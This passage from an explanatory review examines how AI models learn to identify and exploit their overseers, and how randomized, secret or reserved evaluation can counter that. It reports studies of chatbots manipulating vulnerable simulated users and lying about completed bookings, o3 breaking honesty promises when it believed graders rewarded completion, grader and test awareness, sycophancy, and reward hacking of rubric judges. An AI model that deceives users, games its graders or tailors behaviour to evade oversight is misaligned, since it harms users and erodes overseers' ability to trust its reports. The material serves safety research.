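- When the opening messages were identical, so that only the rest of the conversation could help, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of those with the others. If harmful treatment counts as a guess that the user is manipulable, it guessed right about 78% of the time.
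- When the only difference was a favorite color, red for manipulable users and blue for the rest, it again learned faster than it had from profiles suggesting gullibility. Williams and colleagues think a description of the user as gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful.

The color result is a problem for anyone hoping to remove clues by hand, because the clue had no meaning until it was tied to the ratings. The identical opening messages come closest to a hidden draw, but the chatbot still learned to treat the two groups very differently once the conversation was under way.

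Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, and neither was reliable. They mixed ordinary safety data into training, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behavior in the therapy setting barely declined. They also had a second model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In a setting where the chatbot had lied about completing bookings, the veto stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

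Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The chatbot trained with 2% manipulable users scored about the same on tests of flattery and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety data improved chatbots' scores on these tests without making them much safer. A test that averages over ordinary prompts is unlikely to include the clues that trigger the behavior, so Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs on the training prompts.

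The users in the study were simulated, and the models were small and are now old. The study does show that a model can learn in training to pick out a small, exploitable group of overseers without anyone pointing it out. Williams and colleagues think paid annotators are harder to exploit, because a model normally knows nothing about them and can use only tricks that work on average. They make an exception for annotators who converse with the model before rating it.

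Newer models can treat users differently without training on those users' ratings. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) gave 15 sales assistants a goal set by the business that deployed them. Across nine open-source models, the assistants exploited customers who mentioned distress 6.7 percentage points more often than matched customers, and those who mentioned financial strain 10.4 points more often. They exploited customers who knew little about the product slightly less often. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never followed the sales goal, so a capable model does not have to behave this way.

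### Traces of the people who write the questions

Overseers who write their own questions can reveal who they are through their style. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested BERT, an early language model, on three datasets written by paid workers. Telling the model who had written each example raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on science questions and from 82.9% to 84.5% on pairs of sentences. The gain on common-sense questions was 1.7 points, which could have been chance.

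Geva and colleagues then trained the model to recognize each dataset's five most productive writers from the text alone. They scored it with F1, which falls with missed or mistaken attributions and equals 1 when there are none. The model scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on the writers of the common-sense questions, and 0.8 on the person who wrote 24% of the science questions. It scored below 0.5 on the writers of the sentence pairs, which formed a much larger dataset with 380 contributors.

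These workers wrote the questions and did not grade a model's answers. An overseer who only grades leaves no such trace in what the model reads. The risk arises when the person who writes a question, or holds the conversation, also judges the answer. A small pool of overseers increases the risk because the model sees a lot of writing from each member. This is in some tension with the finding from strategic classification that a few well-chosen judges can do as well as many.

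### What a conversation reveals

Text can still contain clues about its writer after names are removed. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They deleted messages in which people described themselves, then asked a language model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. It reached F1 scores of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a history contained most of the information about country and gender.

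The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model took half of the women for men, often because they discussed technical subjects, and it didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. *DAIQ* (2025) likewise found that models' guesses about people from a single question reflected fixed assumptions more than random variation. A simulator that relied on such assumptions would often tailor its answer to the wrong overseer. But training would penalize this and could teach the simulator to use better clues, as it did with the favorite colors.

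Models can also retain what they learn about a person. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), users stated their age or another trait at the start of a conversation. At the end, simple classifiers could still identify the trait from Llama's internal activations with over 90% accuracy. For another model, OLMo, accuracy on age fell to 67%.

A model also doesn't need to know who an overseer is if it can tell what they think. An overseer who hints at the expected answer gives the model what it needs to score well. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on political conversations, it inferred users' opinions from their questions and learned to agree with them even more than it had before. They also cite earlier studies by Perez and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues that found language models tend to confirm users' beliefs.

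### Models that reason about their graders

A model that can infer something about its overseer might still not act on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on their beliefs about graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

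They ran this test on two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and before any safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke its promise 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences on harmless matters of style more than the early ones.

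In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the reasoning that o3 wrote during the same training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. On five of these tests, it named Redwood, apparently after the safety organization Redwood Research, more often than OpenAI. But it seemed to use the word for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, so it is unclear whether it was mistaken about who was testing it.

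A model may take its grader into account more than its written reasoning shows. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that grader awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment.

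All of this concerns what a grader rewards, but an individual simulator also has to know which grader is judging it. The o3 results suggest that a late-stage model would use that information if it had it, but they don't show how often it could tell one grader from another.

### Making overseers harder to recognize

If a chemist judges all the chemistry questions, the model can tell from a chemistry question who will judge its answer. The developer can prevent this by giving every overseer the same mix of questions, but then experts no longer judge mainly questions in their own field.

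The harm from drawing judges regardless of subject can outweigh the benefit of hiding who the judge is. Suppose a pool has three specialists whose errors are independent, and each is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions in their own subject and 70% elsewhere. If each judges only their own subject, a simulator learns the specialist's answers and is right 95% of the time. If the developer instead draws the judge at random and hides the draw, the simulator learns the majority's answer, which is right 89% of the time. The hidden draw does better only if the specialists are right more than about 81% of the time outside their own subjects.

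Academic conferences face a similar choice when they assign reviewers to papers. They usually pick the assignment with the best total match of expertise, but anyone who has the matching scores and the algorithm can work out who reviewed what. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that lets organizers cap the probability of each reviewer-paper pairing. It finds the probabilities that give the best expected match under the cap, then draws an assignment from them. On data from a 2018 machine learning conference, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible total match.

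A model benefits from copying one overseer's mistake only if that overseer has more than a 50% chance of judging the answer. If each overseer's chance is capped at 50%, even a model that knew the assignment rule perfectly would gain nothing from copying an error that only one overseer makes. Any further clue about who is judging could push the chance above 50%, so a developer would want a lower cap, though this would sacrifice more expertise.

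Choosing the overseer after the model has fixed its answer prevents the overseer from leaving clues in the conversation. If one overseer will score a whole group of answers, the choice can wait until the model has written them all. Choosing late doesn't help if the model can predict the choice, for example because one person judges everything in Portuguese. A late choice also prevents overseers from asking follow-up questions about a suspicious answer, and it rules out ratings from the users who asked the questions.

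Uniform wording hides the writer's style. Someone other than the judge could write all the questions, or a model could rewrite them in a standard form. The topics can still reveal who the judge is, and rewriting may change what a question means. Uniform wording also narrows the language that the model learns from. When Geva and colleagues tested their model on science questions from writers it had not seen, accuracy was as much as 23 percentage points lower than with a random split of the data.

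All three measures also make it harder for a model to learn legitimate differences between people, such as how much explanation a beginner needs. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn these differences, but acknowledges that a model that knows someone's values and weaknesses could manipulate that person more precisely than mass advertising can.

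A developer who has taken these precautions could check how well they work. Henry (2024), in *Inferring the Overseer*, describes a test that a team from Atla, a company that builds AI evaluators, designed but had not yet run. A model guesses which of *N* possible evaluators is judging it, and accuracy above 1/*N* means that something is giving the evaluator away. If the model either knows the judge or guesses at random, its accuracy is *a* = *q* + (1 − *q*)/*N*, so

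*q* = (*Na* − 1)/(*N* − 1)

With three overseers, 60% accuracy would mean that *q* is 0.4 and the best simulator scores 98.8%. The design also compares the model's scores when it receives the judge's true name, a false name or no name, to see whether the model can exploit the information.

The guessing test works only if the model gives its best guess. A developer could avoid this problem by training a separate classifier to predict the overseer from the model's full input, much as Geva and colleagues did with question writers. If the classifier succeeds, the input contains clues that the model could use, but a failure wouldn't rule such clues out, because a more capable model might find some that the classifier missed.

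## Does keeping the evaluation procedure secret work, and for how long?

Unlike hiding which overseer is drawn, keeping the whole procedure secret can conceal even the mistakes that all the overseers share. How much this helps depends on what the model does when it doesn't know about those mistakes, and on how quickly it learns about them. Most of the theory concerns people and companies, so how well it applies to a model in training also matters.

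### Applicants who have to guess the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model of strategic classification. It gives the example of a school that admits students partly by the number of books in their parents' home. This number predicts success at school, but parents who learn that it counts can buy books that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues warn that keeping a rule secret is not a robust solution, because information about it may leak and outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. They look instead for rules that stay accurate when everyone knows them, though they accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary.

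A rule of this kind sets a higher bar to allow for gaming. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants, and everyone whose true score is above 0 would repay. Applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 2 points to turn a rejection into an approval. The bank should then require a score of 2. Everyone who would repay will reach it, nobody else will, and every decision is correct as long as applicants know where the bar is.

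Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, ask what happens if the bank uses such a rule but hides it. Applicants estimate the rule from other people's results and adapt to their estimate. The "price of opacity" is the resulting change in the bank's error rate:

price of opacity = error rate when applicants respond to their estimate − error rate when they respond to the real rule

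When the price is positive, the bank would do better to publish the rule.

Even a good estimate of the bar can lead to many wrong rejections. Suppose true scores follow a standard normal distribution and applicants believe the bar is at 1.9 instead of 2. The estimate looks excellent because only 0.6% of applicants have scores between those two values. But everyone with a true score between 0 and 1.9 now raises it to 1.9, just short of the real bar. The bank turns away 48% of all applicants, all of whom would have repaid. If applicants instead believe the bar is at 2.1, the bank loses only 4% of them, those with scores between 0 and 0.1 who wrongly conclude that they can't raise their scores enough.

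Ghalme and colleagues simulated this distribution, giving each applicant a sample of earlier decisions to learn from. When applicants saw very few decisions, the price of opacity was about 0.5. It fell to about 0.3 and leveled off once they had seen around 100, although their estimates of the rule were already very accurate after about 30.

Ghalme and colleagues also prove that secrecy must increase the bank's errors if it changes the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice the error rate under a public rule. A changed outcome can correct a mistake only where the public rule would have made one. If the public rule errs on 10 of every 100 applicants and secrecy changes the outcome for 25, at most 10 of those changes are corrections and at least 15 are new mistakes. When the condition doesn't hold, secrecy may help or harm, and they found cases where it reduced errors.

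In a test on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, keeping the approval rule secret raised the bank's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, the bank wrongly rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under a public rule. Secrecy put people with few connections on the site's social network at a disadvantage because they had fewer decisions to learn from.

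Secrecy could similarly hurt a model that reports honestly. If overseers secretly require a certain length or style of explanation, a model that gives the right answer can still lose points until it learns what they require. The bank, though, is harmed partly because it doesn't know how applicants will respond to a hidden rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that a bank able to predict that response can learn a rule suited to it.

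Keeping the rule secret can also lead to more mistakes when the rule keeps changing. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers applicants who arrive one at a time and know only the rules used in the past. They respond to a weighted average of those rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) or by *k*, the largest number of different starting profiles that applicants can make look the same. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10. Applicants with long memories keep adapting to rules that the decision-maker has already dropped, and their original profiles become harder to infer. These results cover decision-makers who follow a deterministic procedure, so they don't rule out a benefit from drawing the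 rule at random.

### When uncertainty spreads effort

Economists have made a stronger case for secrecy, starting from the reason exam questions aren't published in advance. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates who can't tell which part of the syllabus the test will cover have to study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyzes when this kind of secrecy works. One of its examples is the *U.S. News* ranking of law schools, which published its formula. Some schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, or by creating jobs for their own graduates.

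In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and knows which one is easier, but the employer does not. The employer wants reasonable effort on both. If pay is a published linear function of performance, the worker concentrates too heavily on the easier task. Even a menu of such contracts can't get both the workers who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier to work on both tasks. The employer can instead announce two pay formulas, each favoring a different task, and toss a coin to decide which will apply. Workers who dislike risk then balance their effort so that neither result of the toss leaves them badly off.

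For example, suppose a worker has ten hours, and each hour produces either 1 unit of task A or 0.8 units of task B. The employer will toss a coin to decide which task to pay for, at $4 per unit, and will pay nothing for the other. Spending all ten hours on A earns $40 or nothing, an average of $20. Producing equal amounts of both earns a guaranteed $17.78. A worker who cares only about the average chooses A, while a sufficiently cautious one accepts the lower, guaranteed amount.

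Ederer and colleagues find that the coin toss can beat every published linear scheme, for instance when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker is very risk-averse and performance is easy to measure accurately. A published scheme does better if the worker has no private information or isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if balanced effort isn't valuable enough to the employer. Risk-averse workers also demand higher pay for accepting a gamble.

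The worker knows both formulas but not which one will be used. This secrecy affects the worker's behavior only if the worker dislikes risk. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to increase its average reward, so the model behaves like the worker who takes the gamble. A developer could make the model more cautious, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did when they rated each answer by the low end of its predicted range of scores. This penalizes answers that the overseers disagree about, but it doesn't help when they all make the same mistake.

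### A private benchmark for AI companies

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, applies these ideas to AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compete. It describes a game between an evaluator who wants models to be good at everything society needs and a company that wants a high score.

Let *F* be the set of all tasks that matter and *μ*(*f*) the importance of task *f* to society, with the weights adding up to 1. A model *θ* scores *f*(*θ*) on that task. The evaluator wants the average score across all of *F*, weighted by *μ*, to be as high as possible, but knows only some of the tasks. The company may know others, for example from its own safety tests. The game has three steps:

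1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score.
2. The company builds its model.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator commits to a fixed, published set of tasks, the company builds the model that scores highest on them. Truong and colleagues prove that this can always go wrong when the evaluator doesn't know every task. For any model that falls short of the top score on the published test, there could be a missing task on which it does so much better that society would prefer it, but the company has no reason to build it. The theorem doesn't show that such a task actually exists. If skill at the missing tasks comes with skill at the published ones, a public test may work well.

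Now suppose the evaluator keeps its collection private and scores the model on one task drawn from it at random. The company doesn't know what is in the collection, so it has to rely on its beliefs. Let *π*(*f*) be the weight it gives to task *f*, in proportion to how likely it thinks the task is to be in the collection. The company's best model is then the one that maximizes

Σ *π*(*f*) · *f*(*θ*)

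A company that suspects a task might be on the test may prepare its model for that task, even if the evaluator has never heard of it. A company that overestimates the evaluator therefore prepares for more than the evaluator could check.

The outcome depends on how closely the company's beliefs match society's needs. Truong and colleagues prove that

society's loss ≤ 4*B* · TV(*μ*, *π*)

The loss is the difference in average score between the best possible model and the one the company builds. *B* is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. It is 0 when the company's beliefs match society's priorities exactly, and 1 when the two don't overlap.

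For example, suppose society cares equally about three tasks: reasoning, coding and safety. A published test that covers only the first two, with equal weight, has a distance of 1/3. The bound is then 1.33*B*, which does not limit the loss, because no model can lose more than *B*. If the test is private and the company gives weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, the distance is 2/15, and the bound limits the loss to 0.53*B*.

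The constant can be reduced to 2. Let *d*(*f*), which lies between −*B* and *B*, be the best model's lead over the company's model on task *f*. The average of *d* under the company's beliefs *π* can't be positive, because the company chose the best model by those beliefs. The average of *d* under *μ* is society's loss, so the loss is at most Σ(*μ*(*f*) − *π*(*f*))*d*(*f*), which can't exceed 2*B* · TV.

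Most of the benefit of Truong and colleagues' proposal comes from secrecy, although they present it as randomization. If the company knew the whole collection, its expected score on a random task would be its average score across the collection, and it would prepare only to raise that average. The same averaging lets a mixture simulator succeed against a hidden draw. If the company knew nothing about a fixed collection, it would still have to prepare for everything it thought the collection might include.

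### How fast the secret leaks

A score based on one task is too noisy for a leaderboard. If scores vary across tasks with variance *σ*², averaging *k* tasks reduces the variance to about *σ*²/*k*. But the company sees the tasks after each round, so using more tasks per round also reveals the collection faster.

Truong and colleagues analyze a company that begins with exactly the right beliefs and updates them as it sees the tasks. After *t* rounds it has seen *kt* of them, counting repeats. Its new beliefs are a blend of what it has observed and what it believed before, and the observations have a weight of *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|), where |*F*| is the number of tasks in *F*. The distance between its beliefs and society's priorities can't exceed this weight, so

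society's loss after *t* rounds ≤ 4*B* · *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|)

With 400 tasks in *F* and 4 revealed each round, the bound grows as follows.

| Rounds | Tasks revealed | Weight on observations | Bound with 4*B* | Bound with 2*B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 9% | 0.36*B* | 0.18*B* |
| 33 | 132 | 25% | 0.99*B* | 0.50*B* |
| 100 | 400 | 50% | 2*B* | *B* |
| 300 | 1,200 | 75% | 3*B* | 1.5*B* |

By round 100, the bound has reached half its eventual limit. Since the loss can't exceed *B*, the original formula guarantees nothing after round 33, and the version with the smaller constant guarantees nothing from round 100. If the evaluator revealed 32 tasks at a time, the company would reach the halfway point in round 13. These are all upper limits, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

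The speed also depends on how firmly the company holds its initial beliefs. The formula gives them as much weight as 400 observations. A company that gave them the weight of 10 observations would reach the halfway point in the third round.

### Correcting the test

Leakage matters less if the evaluator keeps improving the test. In Truong and colleagues' model, the evaluator finds one gap in the test's coverage each round and moves a fraction *ρ* of the test's weight to tasks around that gap. Larger gaps are easier to find.

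This helps in two ways. First, the test gets closer to what society needs, so a company does less harm by learning it. With *ρ* = 0.1, the bound's term for the test's original bias shrinks by 10% a round and halves about every seven rounds, though imprecise corrections leave some bias behind. Second, the company's older observations become outdated, so its useful knowledge levels off at *k*/*ρ* tasks, which is 40 when *k* is 4. The weight on its observations therefore stays near 9% instead of rising toward 100%.

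Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They used statistical analysis to identify eight underlying skills and built a pool of 400 tasks. Of these, the evaluator knew only the 90 that required none of four hidden skills. The simulated company had a limited amount of ability to divide among the eight skills.

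In the one-round game, society's average score ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how many skills the company knew about and how many sample tasks it had. The score came close to the best possible when a well-informed company faced a private test. With a published test, the score stayed lower no matter how many of its known tasks the evaluator included.

The repeated game lasted 200 rounds. Without corrections, society's loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With corrections, the loss peaked and then fell. This pattern matches the theory, but the losses were tiny, at most about 0.006. Losses this small are hard to reconcile with the one-round results, because a company that sees 32 tasks a round has seen 6,400 by the end, counting repeats, and should know the test almost as well as if the evaluator had published it.

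The simulation also tested a formula that balances noise against leakage to find the best number of tasks to reveal. At a correction rate of 0.01, the formula gave about 10 tasks, while the best number in the simulation was 3. At a rate of 0.1, the formula gave about 12 and the best number was 34, though many other numbers did almost as well.

Finding the gaps is the hard part. Truong and colleagues suggest looking for them through user complaints, audits and comparisons between different parts of a test. They note that HELM, a large public benchmark from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years while researchers produced hundreds annually. For a pool of overseers, the equivalent of a gap is a mistake they all share. Complaints won't reveal such a mistake if everything looks fine to the people who would complain, as when security footage still shows a stolen diamond on its pedestal.

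A private test can also reward the wrong things. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, 51 customer groups and 13 benchmarks. The companies didn't know exactly how much weight each benchmark gave to different abilities, so they inferred the weights by comparing their scores with what they had expected. Replacing public benchmarks with private ones narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities gained weight in the private version. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast.

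Evaluators can also make special preparation less valuable without hiding anything. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) study having the evaluator train every model on the same data for the test before scoring it. They prove that, under mild conditions, enough of this training removes companies' incentive to prepare specially and ranks models by their underlying quality. In one case study, after the evaluator had trained the models for 3,000 steps, a company would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it would give every model the same practice at predicting a mistaken overseer, so it wouldn't separate models that report honestly from models that simulate the overseer.

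### From a company to a model in training

In all of these games, the strategic party is a person or company that thinks about the test before acting. A model in training doesn't need to. Training makes an answer more likely after the overseer rewards it, whether or not the model believes anything about the overseer's criteria. Keeping the criteria secret therefore doesn't change the average direction of training. If every overseer in the pool approves a false answer, training reinforces that answer as soon as the model happens to try it.

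The leak is also much faster during training. A company might see a new set of scores each month, while a training run might grade a thousand answers before each update. In the example with 400 tasks, a thousand grades would be more than enough to pass the halfway point by the first update. This exaggerates the speed, because a grade reveals less than the task itself, but a long run includes many updates.

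The analogy works better for a model that reasons about its graders. The o3 models that Højmark and colleagues studied changed their behavior when invented documents described different graders. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) that AI evaluations must allow for systems that understand their situation and reason strategically. Secrecy could help with such a model as it does with a company that overestimates the evaluator. If the model suspects that the overseers have a second camera, it may report that the diamond is gone even though everyone who will judge its report has been fooled.

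On a yes-or-no question, however, a model seeking approval would report the theft only if it thought the overseer was more likely than not to know about it. Each time the overseers rejected a true report of a theft during training, the model would have more evidence that there was no second camera. The bluff could last longest on kinds of questions that never come up in training, but the developer has no grades on those questions to check whether it is working.

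### Scores and documents

Scores can leak a test's correct answers even when the answers themselves stay hidden. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how this happens in machine learning competitions like those on Kaggle, where teams submit answers and a public leaderboard shows their scores.

The attack requires no knowledge of the subject. A team submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers and keeps the sets that score above 50%. It then takes a majority vote among them on each question, which combines their small advantages over chance. With *k* submissions and *n* hidden answers, the final score is inflated in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). By a rough calculation, 1,000 submissions on a 4,000-question test would produce a score of about 61%, even though the team would still be guessing on any new question.

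Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The leaderboard's error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking barely changed, because ordinary scoring had caused little overfitting there. Scores can therefore leak much more to someone who sets out to exploit them than to people who are simply trying to improve.

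An overseer used in training can't withhold scores this way without also withholding the feedback the model learns from. Training is also more like the attack than the Kaggle competition, because the model repeatedly tries many answers and training reinforces the ones that score well.

Test questions can also leak. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, draws a comparison with the SAT, the American college admissions test. Students can remember and pass on only a little of what they saw, but an evaluator testing a commercial AI model usually has to send every question in full to the company that runs it. The company could store the questions and train on them later. The paper also cites a 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorized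 the older ones.

A model can also learn about overseers from documents that contain no test questions. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, trained a model on documents describing the biases of reward models. The model then acted on some of these biases even though training had never rewarded it for doing so. Hiding the grades for those biases would not have helped, because the model had learned about them from the documents. To keep a procedure secret, a developer would therefore have to check the training text for descriptions of the overseers, including published research on the common errors of AI judges.

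Secrecy conflicts with the need for outside scrutiny. Truong and colleagues point out that a secret test is harder to trust, especially if the organization running it also sells services to the companies it tests. They recommend keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. For a pool of overseers, the most useful evidence would include a list of their known errors, but that list would also be the most useful information for a model learning to predict them.

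### Overseers reserved for testing

Secrecy lasts longer when an overseer's verdicts never reach the model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, tests face recognition systems on images it keeps from the companies that make them, often even after the test ends. Kaggle holds back part of each test for the final ranking. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) argue for a sealed exam for language models, noting that closed benchmarks only delay some of the problems of public ones.

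Models also seem to recognize private tests less often. According to Kili Technology's *What Meta's Muse Spark Report Reveals About LLM Benchmarks*, Meta's April 2026 safety report found that its Muse Spark model identified public benchmarks as likely tests 19.8% of the time and internal ones 2.0% of the time. A model that doesn't recognize a test has less opportunity to behave differently during it.

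A reserve overseer can catch a simulator only by knowing something that the training overseers don't. In the earlier example with three overseers, a simulator facing a hidden draw gives false answers to 40 of every 1,000 questions. A reserve overseer who knows the truth about all 40 would have a 98% chance of finding at least one false answer in a random sample of 100 questions. If the reserve overseer shared the training overseers' mistakes, the chance would be zero, however well the developer kept the test secret.

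Retraining a model until it passes would undermine this check. Suppose each new training run produces a simulator that has a 10% chance of passing the reserve test. A developer who retrains after every failure has a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts, and the model that passes is still a simulator. Publishing only a pass or a fail, which is similar to the Ladder's approach, limits what each attempt reveals but doesn't prevent this kind of selection.

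To avoid it, the developer has to respond to a failure by changing the training method, for example by giving the overseers better evidence, and then test the result with fresh questions or a new reserve overseer. Even then, the model can learn honesty only from the overseers whose grades it sees.

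## What happens when graders are randomized during reinforcement learning?

Drawing graders at random leaves each answer's average reward unchanged, so in theory it should slow down a model that games its graders but not change the behavior it ends up with. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Rubric Dropout*, which kept the same judge throughout training but randomized the judge's criteria.

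### Changing the criteria at every step

Developers often train models on open-ended tasks using rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer to each prompt. An AI judge checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Some criteria are specific to the prompt, but others, such as "well-organized", appear in many rubrics. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can meet that criterion on every prompt that uses it, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

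Rubric Dropout makes such shortcuts less dependable. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the judge checks each one against the full rubric.
2. The training program discards a random fraction *f* of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the rewards from the rest.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely the answer becomes.

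The program scores all 16 answers on the same criteria and selects criteria again at the next step. If it scored one answer on accuracy and another on layout, comparing their rewards would reveal little about which was better.

Yang and colleagues used two judges. The proxy judge, GPT-4o mini, provided the scores for training. The gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost about 20 times as much, so it graded only test answers, once every 20 steps. The researchers tested the medical models on 1,000 difficult health prompts with rubrics written by physicians, and the science models on 368 research questions. None of the test criteria appeared in the training rubrics for the same prompts.

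Without dropout, the two judges' scores rose together and then diverged. For the largest model, with eight billion parameters (8B), the gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. A constant bias in a judge could not cause this, because it would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

The table shows the average gold score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

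| Subject | Model size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout barely changed the best score that each model reached, but it slowed the decline that followed. In science, the 8B model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The advantage lasted when Yang and colleagues extended training to two full passes through the data, although scores still declined with dropout.

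The improvement was largest on criteria that required substance. With 50% dropout, the 8B model met 44.0% of the criteria on awareness of a patient's context, up from 31.3%, but its score on communication rose by only half a point. The proxy judge still gave far too much credit. At step 600, the share of medical criteria that it accepted but the gold judge rejected was 41.5% without dropout and 37.9% with 50% dropout.

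Discarding 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical score to 27.7, slightly below the score without dropout. Yang and colleagues think the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. A pool of overseers could have the same problem if each checked only a small part of what matters.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because almost every setting had only one training run. When Yang and colleagues repeated 50% dropout with the 4B model in medicine, the second run scored 23.1, down from 26.2 in the first and about the same as without dropout. That 3.1-point gap is larger than the 8B model's gain in medicine. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, and no dropout setting in the table did worse than training without dropout.

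The gold judge can also be wrong. For instance, it may have become stricter as the models' style changed, which would look like a decline in quality. Afrin and Shihab prove that random errors in a single gold judge look exactly like errors that all the training judges share. Two gold judges with independent errors would let a developer distinguish these two kinds of error.

### Why noise might discourage shortcuts

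Yang and colleagues explain the intuition behind their method with a short calculation. Let *wₖ* be the weight of criterion *k*. Let *δₖ* be 1 if an answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, minus the share of the group's answers that meet it. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's lead over the group under the full rubric is *u* = Σ *wₖδₖ*. If each criterion is kept independently with probability 1 − *f*, then

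expected lead = (1 − *f*)*u*

variance of the lead = *f*(1 − *f*) Σ *wₖ*²*δₖ*²

The first formula holds because each criterion counts on a fraction 1 − *f* of occasions. That factor is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect how they compare. The second holds because keeping or dropping a criterion is like tossing a biased coin, which has variance *f*(1 − *f*), and the variances of independent tosses add up. Because the weights are squared, the noise is greatest for an answer whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion.

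For example, suppose two answers each score 5 points above their group's average. The first gets its whole lead from one 10-point criterion, and the second from ten 1-point criteria. Half the group meets each criterion. With 50% dropout, both answers have an expected lead of 2.5 points. But the first answer's lead is either 5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2.5, while the second answer's lead is between 1.5 and 3.5 about nine times in ten, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

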